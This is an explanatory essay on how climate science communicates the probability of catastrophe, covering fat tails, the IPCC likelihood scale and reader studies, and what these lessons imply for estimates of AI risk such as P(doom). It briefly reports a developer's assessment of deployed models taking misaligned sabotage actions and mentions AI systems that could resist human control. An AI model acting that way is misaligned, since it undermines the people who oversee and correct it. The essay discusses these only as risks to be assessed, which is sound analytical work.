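# Communicating the Probability of Catastrophe: What Climate Science Can and Cannot Teach AI

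## What a fat tail is and what a catastrophe probability means

Climate scientists have spent more than thirty years telling governments and the public about outcomes that may be improbable but would be disastrous, such as warming far above the central estimate, rapid loss of polar ice, or a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward. People who study artificial intelligence now have a similar task. Many of them think AI could cause a catastrophe, though they differ on whether that means human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. They often express the worry as a single percentage, informally called P(doom), which is one person's subjective probability of an AI catastrophe. Climate science has a much longer record of putting numbers on disaster and seeing readers misunderstand them, so it is an obvious place to look for guidance. How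 much guidance it can give depends partly on whether the two fields' numbers describe the same sort of thing.

Most of the climate record comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own (IPCC, 2024), and they use a defined vocabulary to say how certain each finding is. An assessment cycle takes five to seven years and produces a report on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis. Governments approve the short summary of each report line by line (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024). They are also the main readers, together with the negotiators at the UN climate talks, though United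 Nations University includes the general public in the intended audience. The seventh cycle (AR7) began in July 2023, and its publication dates are still in dispute. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four options, under which the last of the three main reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. In early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the decision on dates until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

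### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution spreads a total of 100% over the possible values of some quantity. Its tail is the far end, where the values are extreme and the probabilities small. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, the probabilities shrink exponentially or faster, so extreme values soon become negligible. In a fat tail they shrink more slowly, like a power of the value, so extreme values keep a noticeable probability. Weitzman (2011) distinguished fat tails from thin ones this way in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. However, the economist William Nordhaus noted that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition, and one scheme puts the bell curve in a middle class and keeps "thin" for distributions with a hard upper limit.

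Suppose two analysts describe the same quantity, whose best estimate is 3. The first uses a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5, which leaves 2.3% of the probability above 6. The second uses the same curve up to 6 but a power law with exponent 3 beyond it, so the chance of exceeding a value *x* above 6 is 2.3% × (6/*x*)³. Doubling the threshold in this tail always divides the probability by eight, whereas under the bell curve each doubling divides it by a larger factor than the last.

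| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, bell curve | Chance of exceeding it, power law | Average outcome beyond it, bell curve | Average outcome beyond it, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.6 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| 12 | about one in a billion | 0.3% | 12.2 | 18 |

The analysts' estimates at 12 differ by a factor of nearly three million, even though they agree about everything up to 6. Data will not settle the disagreement quickly, especially in climate science, where there is only one Earth to observe. If the second analyst is right, a hundred independent observations would have about an even chance of containing nothing above 9.

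Weitzman made a similar comparison for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Both curves gave a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. For more than 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gave a 1.4% chance and the thin-tailed curve gave less than one in a million. Weitzman called the exercise "little more than conjectural speculation", which was part of his argument that a seemingly technical modelling choice decides whether the extreme case matters at all.

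### Expected loss

An expected loss is the sum of the damage from each outcome multiplied by its probability. Weitzman compares how fast the probabilities fall in the far tail with how fast the damages rise. Under the bell curve, the probabilities fall much faster than the damages rise, so extreme outcomes add little to the expected loss. Under the power law, how much they add depends on how fast the damages rise.

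In the second analyst's distribution, outcomes above 12 make up one eighth of all outcomes above 6. If damage is proportional to the outcome, that eighth accounts for a quarter of the expected loss from everything above 6. If damage grows with the square of the outcome, it accounts for half, compared with about one part in seven million under the bell curve. If damage grows with the cube, the expected loss is infinite, which is the sort of result behind Weitzman's dismal theorem. An analyst who leaves out very unlikely outcomes as negligible can therefore omit most of the expected loss, and with it most of the reason to act.

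Whether a fat tail dominates expected harm depends on how damaging the extreme outcomes are, as well as how probable. Weitzman pointed out that a damage formula then standard in climate economics put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output. If damages are that mild, extreme warming adds little to expected harm, almost regardless of the shape of the temperature tail.

The last two columns of the table show that when a thin-tailed quantity passes a very high threshold, it usually does so by only a little. With the power law in the example, the average outcome beyond any threshold of 6 or more is one and a half times the threshold, so there is no size at which one can say that the worst is probably over. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, concludes that under fat tails there is no "typical" collapse or disaster,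 so people who hear only a forecast of "disaster" learn little about what to prepare for.

### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

The two analysts can at least write down a curve, which is often not possible. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible faces, 1/3 is a sensible estimate of the probability of rolling a star. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six, which supports a confidence of 1/6, and it rules out only two faces, so the true probability could be as high as 4/6. Risk analysts call the chance involved in the roll "aleatoric" uncertainty and the ignorance about the hidden faces "epistemic" uncertainty.

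A second die has all six faces visible, and two of them have stars. The probability of a star is again 1/3, so a single bet on either die is worth the same. Revealing one hidden face of the first die would change its estimate to either 1/2 or 1/4, using the same rule of thumb (the share of visible faces with stars). The estimate for the second die would stay at 1/3 because there are no hidden faces left to reveal. Someone deciding whether to pay for more research, or how far to revise a view after the next experiment, needs to know which die their estimate resembles, and they can't learn that from the probability alone.

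Lohn argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophe, and shows that a single probability can hide it. An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of the weight in favour and three quarters against. Another expert may give 0.1% of the weight to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against, and the remaining 99.6% to not knowing. The second expert's probability is also 25%, because Lohn's formula uses only the ratio of evidence for to evidence against. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. This seems worth doing, although Lohn concedes that the answers would be about as hard to verify as the probabilities are now.

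The same distinction applies at the low end of the scale. A probability can be low because a good deal of evidence counts against the event, or it can be poorly known, in which case people may give a small figure mostly because they habitually give small figures to strange events. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes the IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" as one whose probability is either assessed to be low or not well known. A reader who notices only the word "low" will be reassured in either case.

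A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days can count how many of them were wet. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so every P(doom) is a degree of belief that reflects the person who holds it and the evidence they have. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that television audiences mistake such figures for something closer to a measured rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which polled 272 experts, warns that its averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Climate science also relies on judgement, though to a lesser degree. Physics and measurements constrain the middle of the probability curve for climate sensitivity, but the upper tail lies mostly beyond the range of experience, where Weitzman observes that an estimate has to rely on prior judgement, which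 is largely subjective.

Deep uncertainty is the usual term for situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that should produce them. The IPCC's definition adds disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, a person can still state a probability, but someone equally well informed could state a very different one, and there would be no agreed procedure for deciding between them.

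### How large, or whether at all

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is in a worse position than climate science. Climate analysts attach probabilities to defined observables such as temperature, sea level and extinction rates. For advanced AI, nobody can list the events that might go wrong, so there is no settled set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. This overstates the contrast, since parts of the climate system are deeply uncertain too. But a weaker version holds, because climate scientists who disagree about a probability distribution generally agree on what quantity it describes.

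Climate tails usually describe how large a measurable quantity may become, while an AI catastrophe estimate usually gives the probability that one event happens. A distribution of magnitudes can always be turned into such a probability by picking a threshold and calculating the chance of exceeding it, but that probability alone isn't enough to recover the distribution. Both analysts give a 2.3% chance of passing 6, yet the average outcome in that event is 6.6 for one and 9 for the other. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows that fattening a distribution's tails can even lower the chance of exceeding one standard deviation while raising the consequences of doing so.

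The probability of a yes-or-no event also depends heavily on how the event is defined. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 6 to 9 cuts the probability about 700-fold. If one person takes "catastrophe" to mean a million deaths and another takes it to mean extinction, they may give very different percentages even if they agree about how likely each outcome is. The probability of exceeding a given temperature includes a threshold, but people often quote P(doom) without specifying one.

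The term "fat-tailed" fits AI harm when it describes a range of severities. Carpenter and colleagues borrow an insurance model in which one variable counts harmful events and another gives the size of the loss from each. A fat tail is a property of the second variable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, uses the term this way when it warns that losses from these agents could become heavy-tailed (another word for fat-tailed), with rare, severe events dominating the expected loss. An insurer normally becomes safer by adding policies, but this stops working when tails are heavy enough, because a single loss can dwarf all the others. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, also treats heavy tails as a property of outcomes. The performance of AI models follows power laws as they grow, but Perrier cautions that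 one cannot automatically infer the distribution of a system's harms from the distribution of its parameters.

The term "fat tail" does not apply to a single probability. A 10% chance of human extinction, whether or not it is well founded, has no tail because there is no range of more extreme outcomes over which the probability could decline. Uncertainty about the figure itself is confined to the range from 0 to 100%. A wide scatter of expert answers is a disagreement, not a fat tail. A 10% chance of extinction would dominate almost any calculation of expected loss because the harm is enormous and the probability is not small. An argument about the shape of tails would add nothing to that calculation.

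Some work falls between the two forms. Saeri and colleagues had their experts spread probability over five levels of severity for each of 24 risks, which gives a rough distribution of magnitudes. The top level began at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and had no upper limit. An event that killed two million people and one that killed everybody would both fall in that level. In the range where a fat tail would matter most, the survey therefore gives the probability of a yes-or-no event. Climate science has similar cases, such as the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which is closer to an event than to a magnitude. The climate record on such cases may be more comparable to P(doom) than the temperature curves are.

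## The IPCC's words for likelihood and how readers take them

When IPCC reports give the probability of a finding, they usually express it in words. The 2007 physical-science summary, for example, called it "very likely" that heat waves would continue to become more frequent, which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 90%. "Very likely" is one of a fixed set of likelihood terms, each of which stands for a range of probability. The IPCC also has a separate scale of confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", for how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. The IPCC has had difficulty keeping the two scales apart and has rewritten its guidance twice to try to do so.

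### How the scales developed

The IPCC's first assessment report, in 1990, had no numerical scale. It grouped its main physical-science findings under headings that showed roughly how certain they were. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance for all authors in 2000, during work on the third report, and predicted that such guidelines "will never truly be completed". They proposed a numerical confidence scale on which "very low confidence" meant 5% or less, "medium confidence" 33% to 67%, and "very high confidence" 95% or more.

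*Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports* (Mastrandrea and Mach, 2011) describes how the IPCC's three working groups responded differently to this advice. The group working on impacts followed it closely. The physical scientists devised their own scale of likelihood, because many of their results came from statistics and models and already had probabilities. The group working on emissions cuts, mainly economists and other social scientists, used no calibrated language. The report that combined the three groups' work therefore expressed certainty differently depending on which group a finding came from.

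For AR4, the IPCC (2005) made both scales official and gave them numbers. Likelihood described the chance of an outcome, so "very likely" meant more than 90%. Confidence described the chance that a model, analysis or statement was correct, so "high confidence" meant about 8 out of 10. The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to a prediction, because the chance that "sea level will rise by half a metre" is correct is the same as the chance of that rise.

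Mastrandrea and Mach found that AR4 authors used the two scales in at least four different ways. One disagreement matters a good deal for disasters. Suppose climate models give an extreme outcome a 3% chance, but the authors have only moderate confidence that the models include every relevant process. Some authors would report the models' figure as "very unlikely" and state their moderate confidence separately. Others thought a likelihood should reflect every source of doubt, including doubt about the models, so they would move the estimate towards the middle of the scale and perhaps call the outcome "unlikely". The same evidence can therefore be given an upper limit of 10% in one chapter and 33% in another. Readers of the first chapter will underestimate the danger if they skip the confidence level, and readers of the second can't tell how much of the probability comes from doubt about the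 models.

In 2010, after an outside review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council recommended that all three IPCC working groups describe the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement in words. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) adopted much of this advice in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, so only likelihood terms now have percentages. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) reports that both AR5 and AR6 followed this note, with slight elaborations.

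The IPCC seems to be keeping the note for AR7 as well. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop in February, still cites it as the basis for confidence statements. One of the workshop's aims was to recommend how systematic reviews might strengthen the IPCC's assessment of uncertainty. But the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of AR7's physical-science report for August to October, so any new scale would reach the report's authors late.

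### What the terms mean

The 2010 note has seven standard terms and allows three more from AR4, which the table marks with an asterisk. Most terms for probable outcomes have a counterpart for improbable ones, shown in the same row.

| Term for a probable or even outcome | Probability | Counterpart for an improbable outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
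| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% | none | – |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | none | – |

The ranges are nested, so an event with a 2% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" all at once. "Unlikely" means only that the probability is no higher than about a third (the boundaries are officially "fuzzy"), and the true figure could be far lower.

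The IPCC defines "unlikely" as 0–33%, a range that includes "very unlikely" (0–10%). Ranges without a lower limit are useful because evidence often supports a limit better than it supports an estimate, and authors who can defend "no more than 10%" should not have to claim "no less than 1%" if they can't defend that too. But people don't usually talk this way. Someone who hears that rain is "unlikely" will normally assume that the speaker would have said "very unlikely" if that were true, and so will take it to mean something like 10–33%. A reader who makes the same assumption about an IPCC report adds a lower limit that the authors did not state.

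"Unlikely" can mean a chance as high as one in three, which few people would accept in a matter of life and death. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues state that if an outcome is "likely", every alternative is "unlikely". A report can therefore say that warming will "likely" stay below some dangerous level even when the chance of exceeding it is as high as one in three.

Another problem is that the scale's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. Both analysts in the earlier example would have to use it for an outcome above 12, although one put the chance at about one in a billion and the other at 0.3%. If an IPCC author reported only the likelihood term, readers would not see this disagreement.

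Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues did not intend people to rely this heavily on the terms. They advised IPCC authors to give a full probability distribution or a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of a term from the table when they had enough information. They also encouraged authors to report on the tails of distributions, with numbers where possible, because an improbable outcome may matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible.

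### What authors must do before they choose a term

The table is the best-known part of the 2010 note, but authors are supposed to use it only after several other steps. They first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way count as robust. The authors then rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". They must also explain in the chapter how they reached these ratings, in what the note calls a "traceable account".

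Authors use the two ratings, for evidence and agreement, to judge a level of confidence. There is no formula for this, but confidence should rise with both. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give either a confidence level or a probability. When only one of the two is at the top of its scale, they do so if they can. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only "limited evidence, low agreement".

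How precisely authors can state a finding also depends on what they know about the quantity. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out six cases. In the first, the processes are poorly known or can't be measured, so authors should assign no confidence level and should explain what governs the outcome and which indicators to watch. In the next three, they know only the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, or a range. They can justify a probability for an event or a full distribution only in the last two cases, and they should have high or very high confidence in it, whether it comes from data, models or a formal survey of experts.

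In these last two cases, authors may leave out the confidence level, so a likelihood term that appears alone implies strong evidence. A reader who does not know this rule has no way of guessing it.

Some of the note's other advice concerns how authors form and express their judgements. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so members might write down their individual judgements before discussing them. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from having the wrong model. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" when they have no idea how likely something is, because the term means a probability between 33% and 66%.

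Authors have not always followed the procedure consistently, and the scale has standardised their vocabulary more than their judgements. *Confident, Likely, or Both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that AR5 authors applied the procedure unevenly and that the differences between its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint on evidence about climate policies, criticises confidence statements for often resting on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process.

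*Uncertainty* argues that when every key finding needs a calibrated label, knowledge that doesn't fit the scales tends to be left out of those findings. This could especially affect knowledge about catastrophes, since the evidence is often thin or hard to quantify.

### Whether readers hear the intended probability

David Budescu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how the public understands these terms. In the first, published in 2009, participants read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and stated the probability they thought each phrase conveyed. Their answers differed from the official ranges even when they had the table of definitions in front of them. In a second study, published in 2012, American readers took high-probability terms to mean lower probabilities than the IPCC intended, and low-probability terms to mean higher ones. Their interpretations also varied with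 their politics and views on climate change.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, to check whether the result was peculiar to Americans or to English. They found the same pull towards 50%. They also tested printing the numerical range beside the term in the sentence itself. This brought readers' numbers closer to the IPCC's and helped readers distinguish better between terms. A table of definitions elsewhere in the report is less effective.

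How readers interpret a term also depends on what it describes. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe than when it is neutral. The IPCC knew of earlier evidence for some such effect, and its 2005 and 2010 guidance warned that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. The guidance did not tell authors how to correct for this, and it is hard to see how they could, since different readers will judge the same consequence differently.

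These results suggest that readers will tend to overestimate the probability of a disaster that the IPCC calls "very unlikely". Understanding a sentence that uses this phrase also takes more than getting the number roughly right.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

"There is a small chance of a flood" and "a flood is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the flood happening and the second to it not happening. Psychologists call this the directionality of a phrase. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the IPCC's low-probability terms, which are nearly all negative, were leading readers to conclusions that the IPCC's authors had not intended. They tested this in eight preregistered experiments with a total of 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*.

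The first experiment compared four phrases among 301 UK residents. Two came from the IPCC ("unlikely" and "the likelihood is low") and two were positive alternatives ("there is a small probability" and "there is a small possibility"). Average estimates of the probability each phrase conveyed ranged from 15% to 19%, with no statistically significant difference.

Participants also completed a sentence about why an area would or wouldn't flood. For "unlikely", 91% chose a reason against flooding, such as the area's distance from the river, compared with 21% for "a small possibility". The figure was 86% for "the likelihood is low", even though that phrase contains no negation. AR6 introduced that wording and used it more often than "unlikely" (115 times against 99), so the new vocabulary did little to shift readers' attention from why an event might not happen to why it might.

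The second experiment, with 481 people, compared "unlikely" with "a small possibility". Participants saw a bar chart of sea-level rise in 200 model runs, which ranged from 50 to 90 centimetres with a peak at 70. They then chose the amount of rise that best completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise…". Of those given "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no run had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". The 86% of participants who answered all three questions about the chart correctly chose values outside the range as often as everyone else, so misreading the chart does not explain the difference.

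Strictly speaking, these people were not wrong, because a rise that appears in none of the models may well have a probability near zero, and the IPCC's range for "unlikely" extends to zero. But the result shows that a reader who learns that a 90-centimetre rise is "unlikely" may suppose that none of the models produce it, when some do.

The same participants imagined a television discussion among climate scientists in which one of them called a temperature rise of 3°C either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They judged whether this scientist agreed with the others. With "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed and 22% thought the scientist agreed, whereas with "a small possibility", 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed. Yet "unlikely" had conveyed a slightly higher probability on average (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%).

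One possible explanation is that, in conversation, people often say "that's unlikely" in reply to someone whose estimate seems too high. In earlier work, Juanchich, Teigen and a colleague found that people tended to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, but as "a chance" if the previous estimate was 10%. A reader who sees "unlikely" on its own may therefore assume that someone else gave a higher estimate.

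An imaginary discussion invites people to look for disagreement, so the third experiment used newspaper headlines. In it, 414 people estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with a forecast. For a forecast of 2 degrees of warming in Australia by 2050, estimates were 1.17 standard deviations higher when the headline used "a small possibility" than when it used "unlikely", which is a large difference for a change of wording. "A small possibility" also made the forecast seem better supported by evidence. For a forecast of reduced rainfall in Africa, the difference in agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant.

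One way to avoid "unlikely" is to describe the opposite outcome as "likely". IPCC authors seem to prefer this option, and used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely" in AR6. In the fourth experiment, with 497 people, this wording raised perceived agreement and evidence, but in the fifth the benefit disappeared when the "likely" sentence contained a "not". A sentence about the likely outcome also directs attention away from the dangerous one.

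That experiment is the most relevant to the IPCC because its 802 participants learned that the forecast came from the IPCC. Each read one of four statements about the chance that global warming would reach 3°C under medium emissions.

| Wording of the IPCC forecast | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
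| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range did about as well as the positive phrase. The comparison slightly favors numbers, because "10–33%" has a lower limit that the official meaning of "unlikely" lacks, and a chance of at least 10% gives readers a reason to focus on the event. But "a small probability" also has no stated lower limit and produced nearly the same result, so the lower limit probably does not explain the whole effect.

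Juanchich and colleagues had predicted that the wording would affect concern about climate change, but the differences in the last column are small and not statistically significant. This is a reason not to expect too much from better wording. People given "unlikely" paid less attention to the 3°C outcome and thought that fewer scientists agreed, but they were about as worried about climate change as everyone else. One participant remarked that the negative wording could cause alarm by sounding like a denial that the problem was serious.

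The sixth experiment, with 873 people, did find differences in concern, but participants now rated how much concern the statement was meant to provoke instead of how concerned they felt. The effect on perceived agreement also varied with the forecast. When the forecast was that UK temperatures might rise by more than 2.3°C under low emissions, "a small probability" suggested much more agreement than "unlikely". For a rise of more than 4.1°C on current emissions trends, the difference was not significant. Many participants already expected considerable warming, so calling 2.3°C "unlikely" contradicted them, while 4.1°C was further beyond what they expected. Because the effect was weaker for the more extreme outcome, it may not apply to true catastrophes.

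All the participants lived in the UK, and most made quick judgements about one or two sentences. Policymakers who work with IPCC reports may read such sentences differently, and Juanchich and colleagues call for research on this. But there is some evidence that the wording can affect behaviour. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when they were told there was "a small probability" of one.

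Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording for improbable outcomes that have scientific support. They would keep "unlikely" for claims that people can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. This seems sensible, but it means no phrase is neutral. Choosing between "unlikely" and "a small probability" also means choosing whether to direct attention to the event or away from it. The IPCC's 2010 advice to report both sides, such as the chances of dying and of surviving, partly solves this problem.

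### Using the IPCC terms for AI risk

A 2024 proposal recommends that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's terms by default, especially in public statements about risk. It argues that the public often misunderstands probabilities in a controversial field, that climate scientists have had the same difficulty, and that their terms have survived decades of hostile scrutiny. A shared vocabulary would also spare researchers from inventing their own. The proposal recommends putting the number in brackets after the term each time, the remedy Budescu and colleagues found effective.

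The IPCC's vocabulary is poorly suited to the range of probabilities where much of the AI debate takes place. If a researcher thinks there is a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction, that outcome is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A newspaper could accurately report that the researcher considers extinction by AI unlikely, but most readers would take that as reassurance, and they might also infer that the researcher is disagreeing with somebody more alarmed. Another researcher who puts the chance at 0.01% could correctly use the same word.

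The proposal itself includes an objection about extreme values. The scale stops at 1%, but people who discuss AI risk sometimes need to distinguish much smaller probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. For an event that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, those probabilities correspond to 80 million and 8,000 expected deaths. A regulator might reasonably ban an activity at the first level and permit it at the second. The proposal's answer is that numbers become more important at such extremes, which is right, but it makes the terms less useful. When a sentence already gives a number, "unlikely" mainly adds a hint that the reader should think about the event not happening, so it would be better to write only "a 10–20% chance."

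The table is only the last step of the IPCC's procedure. Before using it, an author must rate the evidence and the agreement among experts, and should normally have high confidence in the probability. These requirements would be hard to meet for AI catastrophe, because experts disagree widely, the event has never happened, and Lohn considers ignorance the main kind of uncertainty about it. An author who applied the 2010 note strictly would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood term. Using the terms without the rest of the procedure would make estimates of P(doom) seem better supported than they are, especially to readers who know that a term appearing alone in an IPCC report implies strong evidence.

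Surveying AI experts does not solve this problem. The IPCC's 2010 guidance note accepts expert surveys as a source of probabilities, but authors still need high confidence in the result. Asking more people who lack good evidence makes the average more stable but not much better supported.

If experts stop at "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability, governments will still have to decide what to do about AI, and they will use their own probabilities, perhaps without noticing. The more useful part of the IPCC's procedure may therefore be its advice on what to report alongside a number or in place of one. AI researchers could list what would make a catastrophe more or less probable, identify indicators to watch, and explain how they reached their judgements.

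They could also assess cause and effect separately, as the 2010 note suggests for severe outcomes that would follow with high certainty from an uncertain cause. For AI, they might give one judgement about whether developers will build systems that can resist human control by a certain date, and another about what would happen if they did. People who agree about the consequences may disagree entirely about whether such systems will be built, and a single P(doom) conceals this.

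### "Very low" risk in developers' reports

AI developers also describe risk in words, often for one model at a time. In a pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not completely negligible, risk of its deployed models taking misaligned actions (ones contrary to what the developer intends) that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. A reader cannot tell from that wording alone whether the company means 1 chance in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

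Readers familiar with IPCC reports could also misunderstand a developer who calls a risk "very low". The developer usually means that there are good reasons to believe the danger is small, but on the IPCC's confidence scale "very low" means that the evidence for a finding is poor. Both may be true of the same model if its developer has found no sign of danger but has few reliable ways of looking. Reports that gave the size of the risk and the strength of the evidence separately would let readers see how much each supports the conclusion.

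A verbal rating also needs a time period and a clearly specified event. The risk from one model during the months that people use it is a small part of the risk from all AI over the coming decades. Someone can therefore consistently call the first "very low" and put the second at 10%, though a reader who sees both statements may suspect evasion. Even the first rating becomes less reassuring as more models are released. If each of twenty successive models had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, each would be "exceptionally unlikely" to cause one, but the chance that at least one of them did would be almost 10%.

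A developer could avoid most of these problems by stating an upper limit, such as "we think the chance is below 1 in 1,000 during this model's deployment", and explaining the evidence for it. The limit would still be a judgement, possibly a poor one. But outsiders could dispute it, compare it with limits for other models, and notice if it rose from one report to the next, so they could hold the developer to it much more easily than to "very low".

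### When language models choose the words

People increasingly get summaries of technical reports from language models, which may turn the reports' numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models do this. They gave each model a list of 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability and asked it to pick one of the IPCC's seven standard terms, along with one of seven phrases for how uncertain the estimate was. Across the lists, the most probable value ranged from 5% to 95%. They described the event in six ways, including as a catastrophic flood, a patient's cancer and a sighting of the northern lights.

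Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model mainly on whether it used stronger terms for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving some terms unused. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always gave the same answer to the same question. The next best model scored 0.78. Most of the others were small, with four to eight billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the largest current systems. The researchers also compared the models' choices with reference values for each term, drawn partly from the IPCC. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, and the other models by averages of 24 to 41. All nine tended to choose terms that overstated the probability.

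A model can perform well on average and still make a serious error at the ends of the scale. GPT-5.4 used all seven terms and always matched a given most probable value with the same term. The lowest most probable value in the experiment was 5%, so the model must have used "exceptionally unlikely", which the IPCC reserves for 1% or less, for events with a chance of around 5% or more. The prompt listed the terms without their definitions, so the model may have spread them across the numbers it was given, as a person might. A reader who applied the IPCC's definition would then take a 1-in-20 chance of a flood or an AI catastrophe to be at most 1 in 100.

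The models were much worse at describing how uncertain an estimate was than at describing likelihood. None scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the numbers were. Giving them the relevant statistics directly did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words. A different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still well below its performance on likelihood. A model that summarises a risk report may therefore preserve the rough size of a probability but lose the information about how uncertain it is. It is probably safest to tell such a model to copy the numbers and the report's own account of the evidence, and to leave out the adjectives.

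## Climate sensitivity: reporting the upper tail of one number

Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has one true value, which nobody knows exactly. Official reports have given ranges for it since 1979. Scientists have since found it much easier to rule out low values than high ones, largely for mathematical reasons.

### Why high values are hard to rule out

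A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, combined the strength of all these feedbacks in one number, *f*. If *f* is 0.5, each degree of warming leads to another half a degree, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total is 1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …), which for any positive *f* below 1 adds up to:

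warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *f*)

In climate models of the time, *f* was about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In one set of models that Roe and Baker cite, water vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height contributed 0.31 to *f*, clouds 0.22, and snow and ice 0.09. Clouds accounted for most of the uncertainty.

With *f* at 0.65, the formula gives 3.4°C of warming. One standard deviation lower, at 0.52, it gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher, at 0.78, it gives 5.5°C. Lowering *f* therefore reduces warming by 0.9°C, while raising it by the same amount adds 2°C. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, calculated that a bell curve for *f* with these values gives a 90% range of 2.1–8.6°C. The top of that range is four times as far from the median as the bottom.

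Estimates from observed warming have a similar shape, because scientists divide the warming by the net heating that caused it. Pollution particles have cancelled an uncertain part of the heating from greenhouse gases. If they cancelled nearly all of it, very little net heating caused the warming so far, and the climate must be extremely sensitive. Roe and Armour's 90% range from observations alone was 1.5–12.1°C.

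### Objections to the formula

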